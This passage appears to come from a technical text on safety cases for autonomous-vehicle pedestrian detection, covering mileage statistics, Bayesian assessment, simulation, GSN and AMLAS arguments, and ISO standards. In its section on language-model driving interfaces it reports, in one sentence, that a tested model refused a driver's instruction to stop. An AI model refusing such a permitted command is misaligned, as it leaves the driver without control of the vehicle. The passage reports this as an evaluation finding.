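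Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this kind of reasoning to whole vehicles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's fatality rate is no worse than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. Showing that the rate is 20% lower than the human rate would take almost 5 billion miles, during which about 43 deaths would be expected. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that the most any developer had driven autonomously was about 1.3 million miles. Even without a death, that distance could only show that the rate was less than about 210 times the human rate.

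The calculation also assumes that the vehicle and the way people use it stay the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher and one of Zhao's co-authors, on this point. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same software version. On a strict reading, a developer that updates its software every month would have to start collecting test evidence from zero after each update.

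### What today's fleets can show

The mileage is now within reach. In September 2026, Waymo (2026), the largest American robotaxi operator, reported 270 million autonomous miles, almost Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, with 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians than its human benchmark. But their test also requires that nobody died and that the system stayed the same, and Waymo has updated its software and vehicles over the years.

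Less severe crashes are more common, so they give stronger statistical evidence. Over about 221 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo's dashboard shows 94% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than the benchmark, or 47 fewer crashes. These figures imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 50. For a count of 3, the 95% upper bound on the expected number of crashes is about 8, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, although an unsuitable benchmark could still bias the comparison.

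Waymo (2025) describes downloadable files containing miles by location, crashes with the identifiers of their reports to the federal road-safety regulator (NHTSA), and comparisons with human benchmarks. Other researchers can use these files to check the company's arithmetic, but crash counts don't show how often perception failed. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so some may have happened when another driver hit a car whose perception was working correctly. They also exclude cases where the car failed to detect a pedestrian but didn't hit them.

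Crash data can still put an upper limit on the rate at which perception misses pedestrians. Suppose investigators found that missed pedestrians had caused none of the crashes in 270 million miles. At one encounter every 100 miles, that is 2.7 million encounters, so the 3/n bound on collisions caused by misses is 1.1 per million. If other protections prevent nine in ten collisions after a miss, the miss rate itself could be ten times higher, at 11 per million or one in 90,000. This limit is higher than the target of one in 250,000, and it depends on the same assumption about other protections. To measure perception alone, a developer has to compare the perception system's output with checked labels.

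### Weighting tests by what the car will meet

An overall score depends on the mix of conditions, as in the earlier taxi fleet example. The operational profile is the frequency of each kind of situation in actual use. The example below divides encounters with pedestrians into three groups.

| Condition | Miss rate | Share in actual use | Share in test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.1% | 80% | 95% |
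| Dry night | 0.5% | 15% | 4% |
| Wet night | 4% | 5% | 1% |

The overall miss rate is the sum of each condition's miss rate multiplied by its share:

in actual use = 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.355%

on the test set = 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 4% = 0.155%

The detector's miss rate in actual use is more than twice its rate on the test set. Wet nights account for 5% of encounters but 56% of the misses. If their share of encounters rose to 10% in winter and the share of day encounters fell to 75%, the miss rate would be 0.55% with the same software.

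Reweighting the test result by the real shares still leaves it uncertain if some groups are small. A test set of 10,000 encounters with the shares in the table has only 100 on wet nights, so four misses there account for more than half of the estimated miss rate. The 95% margin of error on that estimate of 0.355% is about 0.22 percentage points. Dividing the 10,000 encounters into 5,500 by day, 2,300 on dry nights and 2,200 on wet nights would reduce the margin to 0.09 points. The test set should therefore contain a larger share of difficult cases than the road does.

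They also need evidence for the shares, such as fleet logs and weather records. Each group must also be reasonably uniform. If the detector misses 1% of pedestrians on lit wet streets and 10% on unlit ones, the 4% miss rate is an average that depends on the mix of lit and unlit streets.

### Dividing the input into thousands of regions

Smaller groups reduce this problem. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, proposed a reliability assessment model that divides all possible inputs into small cells, and Dong and colleagues developed it further. The probability that a network misclassifies the next input is

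λ = sum over cells i of Op_i × λ_i

where Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i and λ_i is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on points in a square. They divide the square into cells so small that all points in a cell should have the same correct label. From the density of the available data, they estimate how often an input will fall in each cell. They then estimate how often the network fails in each cell by feeding it random points from the cell and counting its mistakes. If a cell contains data with conflicting labels, they assume the network always fails there. They multiply the two estimates for each cell, add the results and calculate how uncertain the total is.

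| Dataset | Error on test data | Average over cells, equal weights | Average weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, weighting raises the estimate by almost two thirds because the network makes most of its mistakes where inputs are common. But the error on the test data is more than three times the weighted estimate. If the test data follow the operational profile, both figures estimate the same probability and should roughly agree. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's robustness to small changes in its input.

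Another reason may be how the method treats empty cells. When a cell contains no data, the method takes the network's most common output there as the correct label. If the network is consistently wrong in that cell, the method records no errors. The gap is largest for the sparse data, which presumably leave the most cells empty, and smallest for the dense data. The main example's 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate, doesn't allow for this kind of mistake.

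Images are much harder to divide. Each image from the underwater robot's camera consists of 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2^196,608 possible images, a number with more than 59,000 digits. Dong and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimated frequencies in that smaller space. They then turned compressed points back into images, tested small changes to a random sample of those images, and weighted the results by frequency.

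They used this method to assess a YOLOv3 detector for six underwater objects, including a pipe and a docking cage. Training the detector on deliberately disturbed images lowered its estimated failure probability. They also tried the method on a wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. The same kind of training reduced the robot's mean average precision from 0.98 to 0.81, and they found that this training could make the robot less reliable. They might have missed this with a robustness test alone, because a network can give stable answers that are wrong.

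The workaround is less convincing for street scenes. The compressed underwater images kept the main objects but blurred the background, and on a street that background could easily include a pedestrian 40 metres away. Dong and colleagues also removed images with more than one label before estimating the cell size, which would exclude most images of city traffic. For road perception, a few dozen groups defined by light, weather and distance are cruder, but engineers can count real misses in each group.

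### Using evidence from before the test

The figure of 275 million miles is based on the assumption that nothing is known about the car before it drives. Bayesian inference instead starts with a prior, a probability based on earlier evidence, and updates it with the test results. This is usually difficult because an assessor has to specify a probability for every possible failure rate, and few can justify so much detail.

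In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with those statements. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The worst-case prior assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that the car is only just worse than human drivers, because an unsafe car is hardest to rule out by driving when it is so close to the human level.

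The prior odds that the car is safe enough are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Over 69 million miles, a car with the human fatality rate has a 47% chance of causing no deaths, and the much safer car has a 99% chance. Driving that far without causing a death multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.47, or about 2.1, which raises them to 19 to 1, so the developer needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

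This result depends heavily on the prior confidence. If it is 10% instead of 90%, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, and if it is 95%, the claim passes without any driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying the 90% with simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car. But that system still needs a signal to stop, and if the signal comes from the same perception, the 90% already assumes much of what the test was supposed to show.

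The same approach can carry evidence over to a new city or software version. Suppose the car has completed its 69 million miles in one city. If the assessor is 99% sure that the car will be at least as safe in another, it needs 19 million more miles there without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million. This is more than the first city required, because the assessor no longer has the 90% confidence in the car's safety that reduced the requirement there.

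Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either lets the car continue or intervenes, so it can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. If its first failure is a false alarm, the worst-case confidence that it meets its target can fall to zero and stay there however much more testing is done. This can happen when the assessor cannot rule out that a monitor good enough to meet the target almost never raises false alarms. The confidence can recover if the assessor has evidence that even a good monitor makes each kind of error at some minimum rate.

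A log that records only "one failure" does not show whether the monitor missed a pedestrian or raised a false alarm, and can make the monitor appear more reliable than the evidence justifies. Developers should therefore record the two separately. Salako and Muhammad also caution that treating successive decisions as independent is only an approximation, so correlated frames remain a problem.

### What simulation can add

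Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, 500 times the distance it had driven on roads by then. Simulated miles can't simply replace road miles in the 3/n formula. A simulation that gives the planner a ready-made list of objects tests the planner but not perception. To test perception, the simulator has to generate realistic camera, lidar and radar signals, including the effects of rain and dirt.

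A simulator can run difficult cases more often than they occur on the road. If wet nights make up 5% of encounters on the road but 50% in the simulator, engineers can count each simulated miss on a wet night as 0.05/0.50, or a tenth of a miss. This technique, called importance sampling, gives a more precise estimate from the same number of runs when failures are concentrated in rare conditions. Engineers still need to know how common those conditions are on the road, and any error in how the simulator reproduces wet nights directly affects the estimate.

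If a monitor brakes for a pedestrian and no collision follows, the road log doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Engineers can replay the scene in simulation without the braking, but they have to model how the pedestrian would have reacted, so Salako and Muhammad treat the result as plausible rather than definitive. The same replays could test the assumption that other protections prevent nine in ten collisions after a miss.

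Simulated tests can't show that the real miss rate is lower than the rate at which the simulator might overlook real misses. Suppose perception misses nobody in 10 million simulated encounters, which puts an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the simulated miss rate. Engineers then recreate 200 randomly chosen real encounters in the simulator and find none where the car missed someone in reality but detected them in simulation. By the 3/n rule, such mismatches could still occur in up to 1.5% of real encounters, so the real miss rate could also be about 1.5%. Engineers could lower that figure by comparing more real encounters with their simulated versions, but not by running another 10 million simulations.

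## Joining the evidence into one argument

A clean record in simulation, a low calibration error and an accurate Data Card each support a different claim, but none is enough to show that a car is safe around pedestrians. An assurance case has to show how these claims together support that conclusion and which assumptions they need. It should also let engineers work out how much of the argument still holds if one of the claims turns out to be false.

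### Goals, strategies and evidence

Safety engineers often draw an assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram with a fixed set of parts:

- A goal is a claim, such as "the detector finds pedestrians at night".
- A strategy explains how engineers divide a goal into smaller ones, for example one for lit streets and one for unlit streets.
- Context states what a claim applies to, such as an ODD or a software version.
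- An assumption is something the argument relies on but doesn't prove.
- Evidence, which GSN calls a solution, is a test report, analysis or other document that supports the lowest goals.

A diamond under a goal means engineers haven't finished supporting it, so readers can find the acknowledged gaps quickly. But a diagram can look complete even when the reasoning is poor. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, point out that GSN shows how an argument is structured but gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. For example, the notation has no rule against supporting a claim about real streets with a simulation in which no pedestrians were missed.

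Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide GSN templates for learned components, together with a process for producing the evidence. It has six stages:

1. Scoping: engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. For example, it might have to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. If a conventional component provides a backup, the learned one may have less to do.
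2. Safety requirements: engineers translate this into measurable performance, such as a position error of at most 5 pixels, and robustness, such as finding people in any pose. Experts review the result, or engineers simulate a system that meets the requirements and check that it operates safely.
3. Data: engineers specify and collect separate datasets for development, internal tests and final verification.
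4. Learning: developers train candidate models, choose one and record their reasons.
5. Verification: people who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on data the developers haven't seen. They can also use mathematical proof, although a proof that tiny changes to pixels don't alter the output says little about rain.
6. Deployment: engineers install the model in the target system and test whether the whole system still meets its safety requirements.

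Engineers can go back to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a problem. Each stage also produces part of the argument. In the part about data, engineers claim only that the data are good enough to make a safe model possible, because good data can't guarantee one.

In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues assume that the system's safety requirements are correct and leave the proof to the safety case for the whole vehicle. If the car cannot stop within 50 metres, a team could complete all six stages successfully and still produce a dangerous car. A requirement to detect objects early also would not have addressed the main problem in Tempe, where radar detected the woman from 107 metres away.

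### What each standard contributes

Several standards help fill in the parts that AMLAS takes as given:

| Document | Subject | Contribution to the argument |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electrical and electronic faults | Claims about failed sensors, computers and brakes |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse | Claims about hazards in a car with no faults |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Requirements and evidence for the model and its data |
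| ISO/TS 5083 | Automated driving systems, particularly at Levels 3 and 4 | A framework that joins the other ISO documents at the level of the whole system |
| UL 4600 | Safety of autonomous products | The safety case as the centre of development |

ISO/PAS 8800 adds to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 without replacing either. Abbaspour and colleagues show how the three work together with the example of a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Suppose the car is on a similar road near a motorway, but a learned component wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car later leaves its lane and hits something.

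ISO 26262 rates a hazard by the severity of the harm, how often the situation occurs, and how easily people can control it. Abbaspour and colleagues rate this hazard as needing only ordinary quality management, partly because the driver is still responsible. ISO 21448 requires closer analysis of the same hazard, because it could cause an injury that the driver might not be able to prevent. ISO/PAS 8800 then also applies, because a learned component can cause the hazard.

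Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers derive requirements for the component from several sources, including the safety analysis, known weaknesses and desirable properties such as robustness. They then link each requirement to the data it needs, so that someone who changes either one can find what it affects in the other. Abbaspour and colleagues derive nine requirements for their example. One requires the car to alert the driver and begin slowing within 100 milliseconds if its confidence that it is inside the ODD falls below 0.80.

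The example also shows how easily limits set at different levels can become inconsistent. One requirement allows one false classification in ten hours, while the suggested limit for the whole system is one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, a car covers 1,000 kilometres in ten hours. The two limits are therefore consistent only if at most one false classification in 1,000 leads to an undesired event, and this assumption needs supporting evidence.

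Developers can produce every document these standards require and still have no safety argument. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, call this a "checklist" mentality. They cite Hobbs and colleagues, who observe that developers can read ISO 26262 as leaving the safety case until just before deployment, and UL 4600 as building the product around the safety case. Starting the safety case late also biases the argument, because engineers tend to build it on whatever evidence they already have. For example, a team with an excellent benchmark score but no recordings from rainy nights will be tempted to base its argument mainly on the benchmark score.

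### The pedestrian argument

The example below is for an invented Level 4 taxi and uses the risk targets and stopping distances given earlier. On a wet road, the taxi needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The argument requires 35 metres, which leaves some room for errors in the pedestrian's estimated position.

- Top claim: within the ODD, the taxi kills at most half as many pedestrians per mile as human drivers do.
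  - Context: the taxi has six cameras and one lidar. It drives on city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather and rain but not in fog or snow.
  - Strategy: consider each way the taxi could hit a pedestrian. The claims below deal with failures of perception, which receive half of the accepted risk.
  - Hazard link: perception stays within its share of the risk if it reports pedestrians in the taxi's path at least 35 metres ahead and fails to do so in no more than one encounter in 250,000.
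    - Evidence: the risk calculation, braking tests on wet roads, and simulations in which engineers delay or delete detections.
    - Assumption: the planner slows down wherever someone could step out less than 35 metres ahead, and other protections prevent nine in ten collisions after a miss.
    - Refutation: in a test, the taxi hits a pedestrian whom perception had reported 35 metres ahead.
  - Model claim: the detector recognises pedestrians in every condition in the ODD, and its stated uncertainty matches its errors.
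    - Evidence: recall and calibration error for each condition, and saliency maps that have passed masking tests.
    - Assumption: the test recordings resemble the streets where the taxi will drive.
    - Refutation: on rainy nights, only 60% of the boxes with a confidence of 90% are correct.
  - Data claim: the training and test data cover the ODD, their labels are accurate, and the two sets are independent.
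    - Evidence: the Data Card, an audit of the labels, and the distances between training and test locations.
    - Assumption: the engineers' list of conditions and types of pedestrian leaves out nothing important.
    - Refutation: the taxis regularly encounter people with walking frames, and the datasets contain none.
  - Sensor claim: when a pedestrian is in view, the cameras or the lidar capture enough to detect them, and one condition rarely defeats both.
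    - Evidence: counts of pedestrians missed by both detectors in each condition, and alignment checks.
    - Assumption: the sensors on the taxis have the same positions as those on the test cars and are equally clean.
    - Refutation: on rainy nights, both detectors miss the same person ten times as often as the argument allows.
  - Reliability claim: in actual use, perception misses a pedestrian dangerously in no more than one encounter in 250,000.
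    - Evidence: 750,000 independent encounters without a dangerous miss, in the mix of conditions that the taxis meet.
    - Assumption: neither the system nor the mix of conditions has changed since the test.
    - Refutation: seven dangerous misses in 750,000 encounters.
  - Runtime claim: if the taxi leaves its ODD or perception becomes unreliable, the taxi detects this and slows down in time.
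    - Evidence: track tests in artificial fog, and rates of missed and false alarms.
    - Assumption: whatever degrades the detector doesn't also disable the monitor.
    - Refutation: the taxi drives into a fog bank at 50 km/h without an alert.

A single dangerous miss would not refute the reliability claim. If the true rate were one in 250,000, engineers should expect three misses in 750,000 encounters, so after one miss they would only need a longer test. Seven or more misses would occur about 3% of the time at that rate, so observing that many would be a good reason to reject the claim.

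Testing the reliability claim directly takes 750,000 encounters, or about 75 million miles of driving, which a developer cannot repeat for every software version. The model, data and sensor claims can justify some confidence before the taxis have driven that far, and conservative Bayesian inference can use that confidence to shorten the test. These claims also help engineers find the cause of a miss.

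### How the claims depend on each other

In the argument, the calibration result holds only for the conditions that the Data Card lists, whereas on a checklist the calibration report and the Data Card are separate items that can each pass without the other. If the card does not list snow, a calibration error of 1 percentage point cannot be used to judge the detector's confidence in a snowstorm. The runtime claim then has to cover snow, because the taxi must recognise it and stop driving.

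A gap in the data can also undermine the sensor claim, for example if annotators never labelled wheelchair users for either the camera or the lidar network. If the test set has the same gap, counting joint misses wouldn't reveal the problem, because an unlabelled person can't be counted as a miss. The sensor claim would then appear well supported, but by evidence that relies on the faulty labels.

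Saliency maps might expose such a gap. Suppose an engineer averages the maps for thousands of detected pedestrians and finds that almost all of them highlight moving legs. Someone should then check how many people in the dataset use wheelchairs or wear long coats. The engineer made the maps to support the model claim, but they may be most useful as a reason to doubt the data claim. A checklist that only records whether explanations were produced could miss this.

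The claims can also support each other in a circle. A team might argue that its dataset is complete because the detector performs well on it, and that the detector's results are meaningful because the dataset is complete. Each claim looks supported if a reviewer reads it separately. To break the circle, the team needs outside evidence, such as hospital records of pedestrian injuries or recordings from another company's cars.

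### Lowering the sensors by 30 centimetres

Suppose the manufacturer introduces a lower taxi, so the rack that holds the cameras and the lidar is 1.6 metres above the road instead of 1.9. The network and its weights are unchanged.

The data claim is the first to lose support. Hawkins and colleagues give an example requirement that every data sample should have a sensor position representative of the vehicle's, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* adopts it. The Data Card is still accurate, but it describes recordings from a different height. In simulations by Hallyburton and colleagues, a camera detector trained on views from vehicles failed completely on views from the roadside. A 30-centimetre change is far smaller and may do no harm, but the developer needs evidence of that.

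The new height also changes which parts of a pedestrian are visible. For example, a child 1.1 metres tall might stand 5 metres behind a car bonnet that is 1 metre high and 10 metres from the sensors. The sensors would see the top 55 centimetres of the child from the old height but only the top 40 centimetres from the new one, so fewer lidar beams would reach the child. The counts of joint misses that support the sensor claim come from the old height and may now be too low.

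For the model claim, engineers fitted the calibration constants to boxes from the old recordings. If the scores shift, they have to refit the constants and choose the confidence threshold again. If the runtime monitor compares each frame with the training data, it might also treat ordinary streets as unfamiliar and raise constant alarms.

The 750,000 encounters supporting the reliability claim also came from the old taxi. Much of the evidence for the hazard link remains valid if the lower taxi brakes as well as the old one. The labels on the old recordings are still correct, and tests that gave the planner a ready-made list of objects still apply.

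Routine checks could easily miss all this. A self-check of camera alignment, like the one Abbaspour and colleagues propose running every ten minutes, can detect a camera knocked out of place. But after installing the lower rack, technicians would measure its position and enter the new values, so the check would pass. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a developer to approve a modified AI system again before release, but a team that thinks the AI system is only the network might decide that it hasn't modified anything.

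A sensible first test is to fit both racks to one car and record the same 2,000 pedestrians from both heights. If the detector finds every pedestrian from the new height that it found from the old one, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.15% on the share of newly missed people. That would be a good reason to keep using much of the old data. However, 0.15% is 375 times the permitted rate of dangerous misses, so the reliability claim would still need either more driving or a separate justification for carrying over the old results.

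### Three published approaches

*The missing link* (Salay and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on the hazard link. It proposes a template called ISCaP, which connects the argument about the whole vehicle to the evidence about one perception component. The template divides the safety claim by "hazardous misperception patterns", which are patterns of perception error that can lead to harm. For the invented taxi, one pattern might be failing to report a pedestrian in its path until they are less than 31 metres away.

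This lets specialists in vehicle behaviour determine which patterns are dangerous while perception engineers measure how often each one occurs. If the developer replaces the detector, they can keep the same list of patterns and measure only the rates again. That stability is an advantage over an argument built on average precision, which would include many errors that don't affect the taxi's driving.

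But the list depends on the rest of the driving system. In Tempe, a changing label was dangerous because the tracker discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever the label changed. If the tracker had kept them, the same sequence of labels might have been harmless. Engineers who change the tracker or planner therefore have to check the patterns again, even if they don't change the perception system.

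*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* covers every step from hazard to test for one learned component. SMIRK is a Level 1 system, so the driver stays in charge and the system only adds emergency braking. Its ODD is deliberately narrow, limiting the car to 70 km/h and assuming an upright pedestrian. Even so, the developers had to produce all 34 of the documents and other items of evidence that AMLAS prescribes.

SMIRK's radar first looks for an object that the car would hit within 4 seconds, or 78 metres at top speed. A camera detector then checks whether the object is a pedestrian. If it is, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of simple rules rejects impossible results such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the detection passes every check.

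The developers identified two hazards. Missing a pedestrian is very severe, but the driver can still brake. Braking for no reason is also potentially fatal, and the driver has almost no chance of counteracting it. From these hazards they derived requirements for the detector, including:

- It must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It must produce no more than one false detection per 1,000 images.
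- In 99% of sequences of five images, it must not miss a pedestrian more than once.
- It must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.

These limits are far looser than one dangerous miss in 250,000 encounters, although the units differ. A miss rate of 7% may be tolerable when an attentive driver is the main protection, but it would be hard to defend for a driverless taxi. If an image doesn't resemble the training data, SMIRK doesn't brake, whereas the taxi slows down. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, so a single wrong rejection can stop it from braking for a real pedestrian. The developers chose this rule for an ODD with only one object at a time, and it makes some sense as a way to avoid needless braking, but it would be dangerous in a driverless car.

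Engineers from a company that hadn't developed the model tested it on the verification data, with separate results for groups such as children, running pedestrians and people at the edge of the image. To test the whole system, the developers reduced 2,430 combinations of car speed and pedestrian position, appearance, speed and direction to 25 scenarios that cover every pair of values. They added 13 scenarios in which the car should not brake for cones, cubes and other simple shapes, then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%.

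Tests at the two levels can give conflicting results. The model test counted a detection as false if its box overlapped the true box by less than half of their combined area. In one example the overlap was 0.3, so the detection counted as false, but the box contained part of a pedestrian and braking would have been correct. The developers conclude that tests on single images can't replace tests of the whole system, which is also the reason for Salay and colleagues' template.

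SMIRK's developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. They add that simulated data particularly limit what they can conclude from examples without pedestrians. The check for unfamiliar images was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. The detector's safety requirements apply only after the radar has reported an object, and the safety case doesn't cover the radar. If the radar misses someone, the camera detector never receives the image, and the car can hit the person without breaking any requirement in the list above.

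Chen and colleagues, at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, address the separate risk that engineers leave out whole areas of the argument. They use Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, which requires a "side claim" to justify each step of reasoning and includes defeaters, the specific reasons for doubt, in the diagram. It also limits the steps to five types. For example, "concretion" replaces an abstract claim such as "the taxi is safe" with a measurable one, and "calculation" derives one number from others.

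They also add a scheme for dividing the top claim. Engineers split it into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, then divide each part into the steps of its own development process. For every step, they consider people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment, six headings borrowed from factory quality control. They enter the results in spreadsheets, from which software can later generate the diagrams.

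The scheme would probably help with the lower taxi. The heading "machines" should prompt someone to ask about the rack, and "measurements" about calibration. The scheme also extends into the period after deployment, which Chen and colleagues consider a weak point of AMLAS. But their aim of identifying a "complete set of safety arguments" is too ambitious. A team can fill in all six headings for every step and still not think of a pedestrian trapped under the car. The headings organise what engineers know, but they can't show that nothing is missing.

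### When there is no separate perception output

All the arguments so far rely on a step where the perception system outputs a pedestrian detection, but some newer systems have no such step. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text, such as a passenger's instruction, and produces driving actions directly. It may also output a text description of its actions.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two GSN templates. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. The paper divides each claim by situation, such as turning at an intersection, overtaking or reversing, because an instruction that is safe in one situation can be dangerous in another.

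They apply the templates to SimLingo, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator using only a camera. Their hazard analysis includes the claim that SimLingo processes camera information properly, but they don't develop this claim in the templates, and they leave conflicting perception and uncertainty to future work. This is a serious gap, because a car can't recognise "reverse" as a dangerous instruction unless it has detected the child behind it. The new claim about instructions therefore depends on most of the old argument about pedestrians.

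Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, test a more limited use of language models, an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken commands into code that controls the car. They tried four models with 30 commands for motorways, intersections and parking, and one model refused an instruction to stop. Some responses took less than 0.1 seconds, but some of the more capable models took many seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in three seconds.

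Faster models may solve the problem of delay. The claim about data is harder to support, because a carmaker that buys a general-purpose model has no control over its training data and usually can't inspect them. Feakins and colleagues draw their safety argument in GSN and mark several claims as incomplete, including those about fine-tuning the model and monitoring it while the vehicle is driving. Marking these gaps makes the argument more useful to a carmaker, because it shows what evidence to ask for before buying a model.

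For the taxi, replacing separate perception and planning with a single network would affect the claims as follows:

| Claim | Does it survive? | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard link | Must be recast | Engineers specify when the taxi must brake, since it no longer reports pedestrians |
| Model | Must be recast | Recall and the calibration of boxes no longer apply; engineers measure errors in the planned motion |
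| Data | Yes, but with more to prove | The data also have to contain good driving, and may include material the developer can't inspect |
| Sensors | Partly | Fog has the same physical effects, but there are no separate detectors whose joint misses engineers can count |
| Reliability | Yes | Engineers count late braking, so perception and planning share one target |
| Runtime response | Partly | Checks for unfamiliar images still apply; checks on boxes and tracks don't |

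The reliability claim is least affected because it depends on what the taxi does. But it becomes less informative, since a late stop could mean the network didn't recognise the pedestrian, or recognised her and responded badly. Some explanations can help show which happened. Engineers can hide the pedestrian in a recorded image and see whether the braking command changes. If it doesn't, the network's decision to brake or keep going probably didn't depend on her.

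Developers can also train the network to produce boxes alongside its driving actions. They could then measure recall and calibration again, but a correct box doesn't prove that the network used it to drive. The network might draw a box around a pedestrian and continue towards her. Written commentary has the same weakness. If SimLingo generates a comment that it is slowing for a pedestrian, someone still has to check that it would have kept its speed without her.

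A more robust option is to keep a separate emergency brake with its own detector. The original pedestrian argument then applies to the brake, but with a less demanding target because the main network should already prevent most collisions. This relaxed target is justified only if the two systems rarely fail together, which is doubtful if the developer trains both on recordings from the same fleet.

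## Challenging, reviewing and updating the argument

The emergency brake's detector may have learned the same gaps as the main network, and this doubt is an example of a defeater. Chen and colleagues explain that developers using Assurance 2.0 must answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk.

Engineers look for defeaters by asking what could make each claim, assumption and step of reasoning fail. Accident reports help, and so do people who didn't build the system, such as the technicians who maintain the cars. For each defeater, the engineers need to record which part of the argument it would undermine, what evidence would settle it, what they found, and what would make them reconsider it.

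### Two defeaters against the pedestrian claim

The argument for the invented taxi requires perception to report pedestrians at least 35 metres ahead and to fail in no more than one encounter in 250,000. Suppose a technician points out that the test team washed its cars every morning, while the operator plans to wash the taxis every third day. This challenges the assumption that the taxis' sensors will be as clean as those on the test cars.

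Engineers could drive a taxi past 200 dummy pedestrians on a wet night at the end of the third day, then clean the sensors and repeat the drive. Suppose the clean sensors first report the dummies at an average of 58 metres and never closer than 43, while the dirty sensors average 46 metres and report six dummies only within 35. The technician was right, so the operator agrees to daily washing and the engineers repeat the test with one day's dirt. If the shortest reporting distance is now 41 metres, they can add daily washing to the assumption and mark the defeater as resolved.

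The distances matter more here than the number of failures. By the 3/n rule, a test with 200 dummies and no late reports only limits the rate of late reports to 1.5%, which is 3,750 times the target. The distances show that a day's dirt reduces the taxi's margin only slightly. They don't show the effect of a lump of mud from a passing lorry, so that becomes a new defeater against the runtime claim.

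A second reviewer notices that the test recordings include almost no people lying in the road. Suppose the taxis encounter such a person once in 2 million miles, which is once in 20,000 encounters. If perception missed all of them, these cases alone would cause 12.5 times the permitted number of misses. Missing 8% of them would be enough to reach the limit.

The developer can't wait for real cases, so it stages them with dummies. If perception misses none in 375 trials, its miss rate for people lying down is probably below 0.8%. A rate of 0.8% would use a tenth of the allowance. But the trials can't include every posture, and a dummy may reflect laser light differently from a person. If the developer accepts this remaining doubt, the record should give the estimated share of the allowance, the name of the manager who accepted it, and an event that reopens the question, such as the first time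 a taxi is late in reporting a real person lying in the road. Recording these entries lets a reviewer dispute them.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

People who have spent years on a system tend to look for evidence that it works. They may also record only the defeaters they already know how to answer. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0.

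The best-known safety case to fail in this way was for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the work had become a paper exercise, undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. Chen and colleagues make the milder complaint that engineers sometimes draw the diagrams to document decisions they have already made.

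Published safety cases also suggest that some teams use them to look for problems. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, collected figures for six published cases, including one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The average case had 144 claims, 110 items of evidence and 99 defeaters. Five of the six listed unresolved defeaters, 100 in total, or about 15% of the defeaters in those five. A team that only wanted its case to look free of problems would have little reason to publish unresolved doubts. However, we can't tell from these counts whether any defeater led to a safer design, and teams that publish their cases may be more careful than most.

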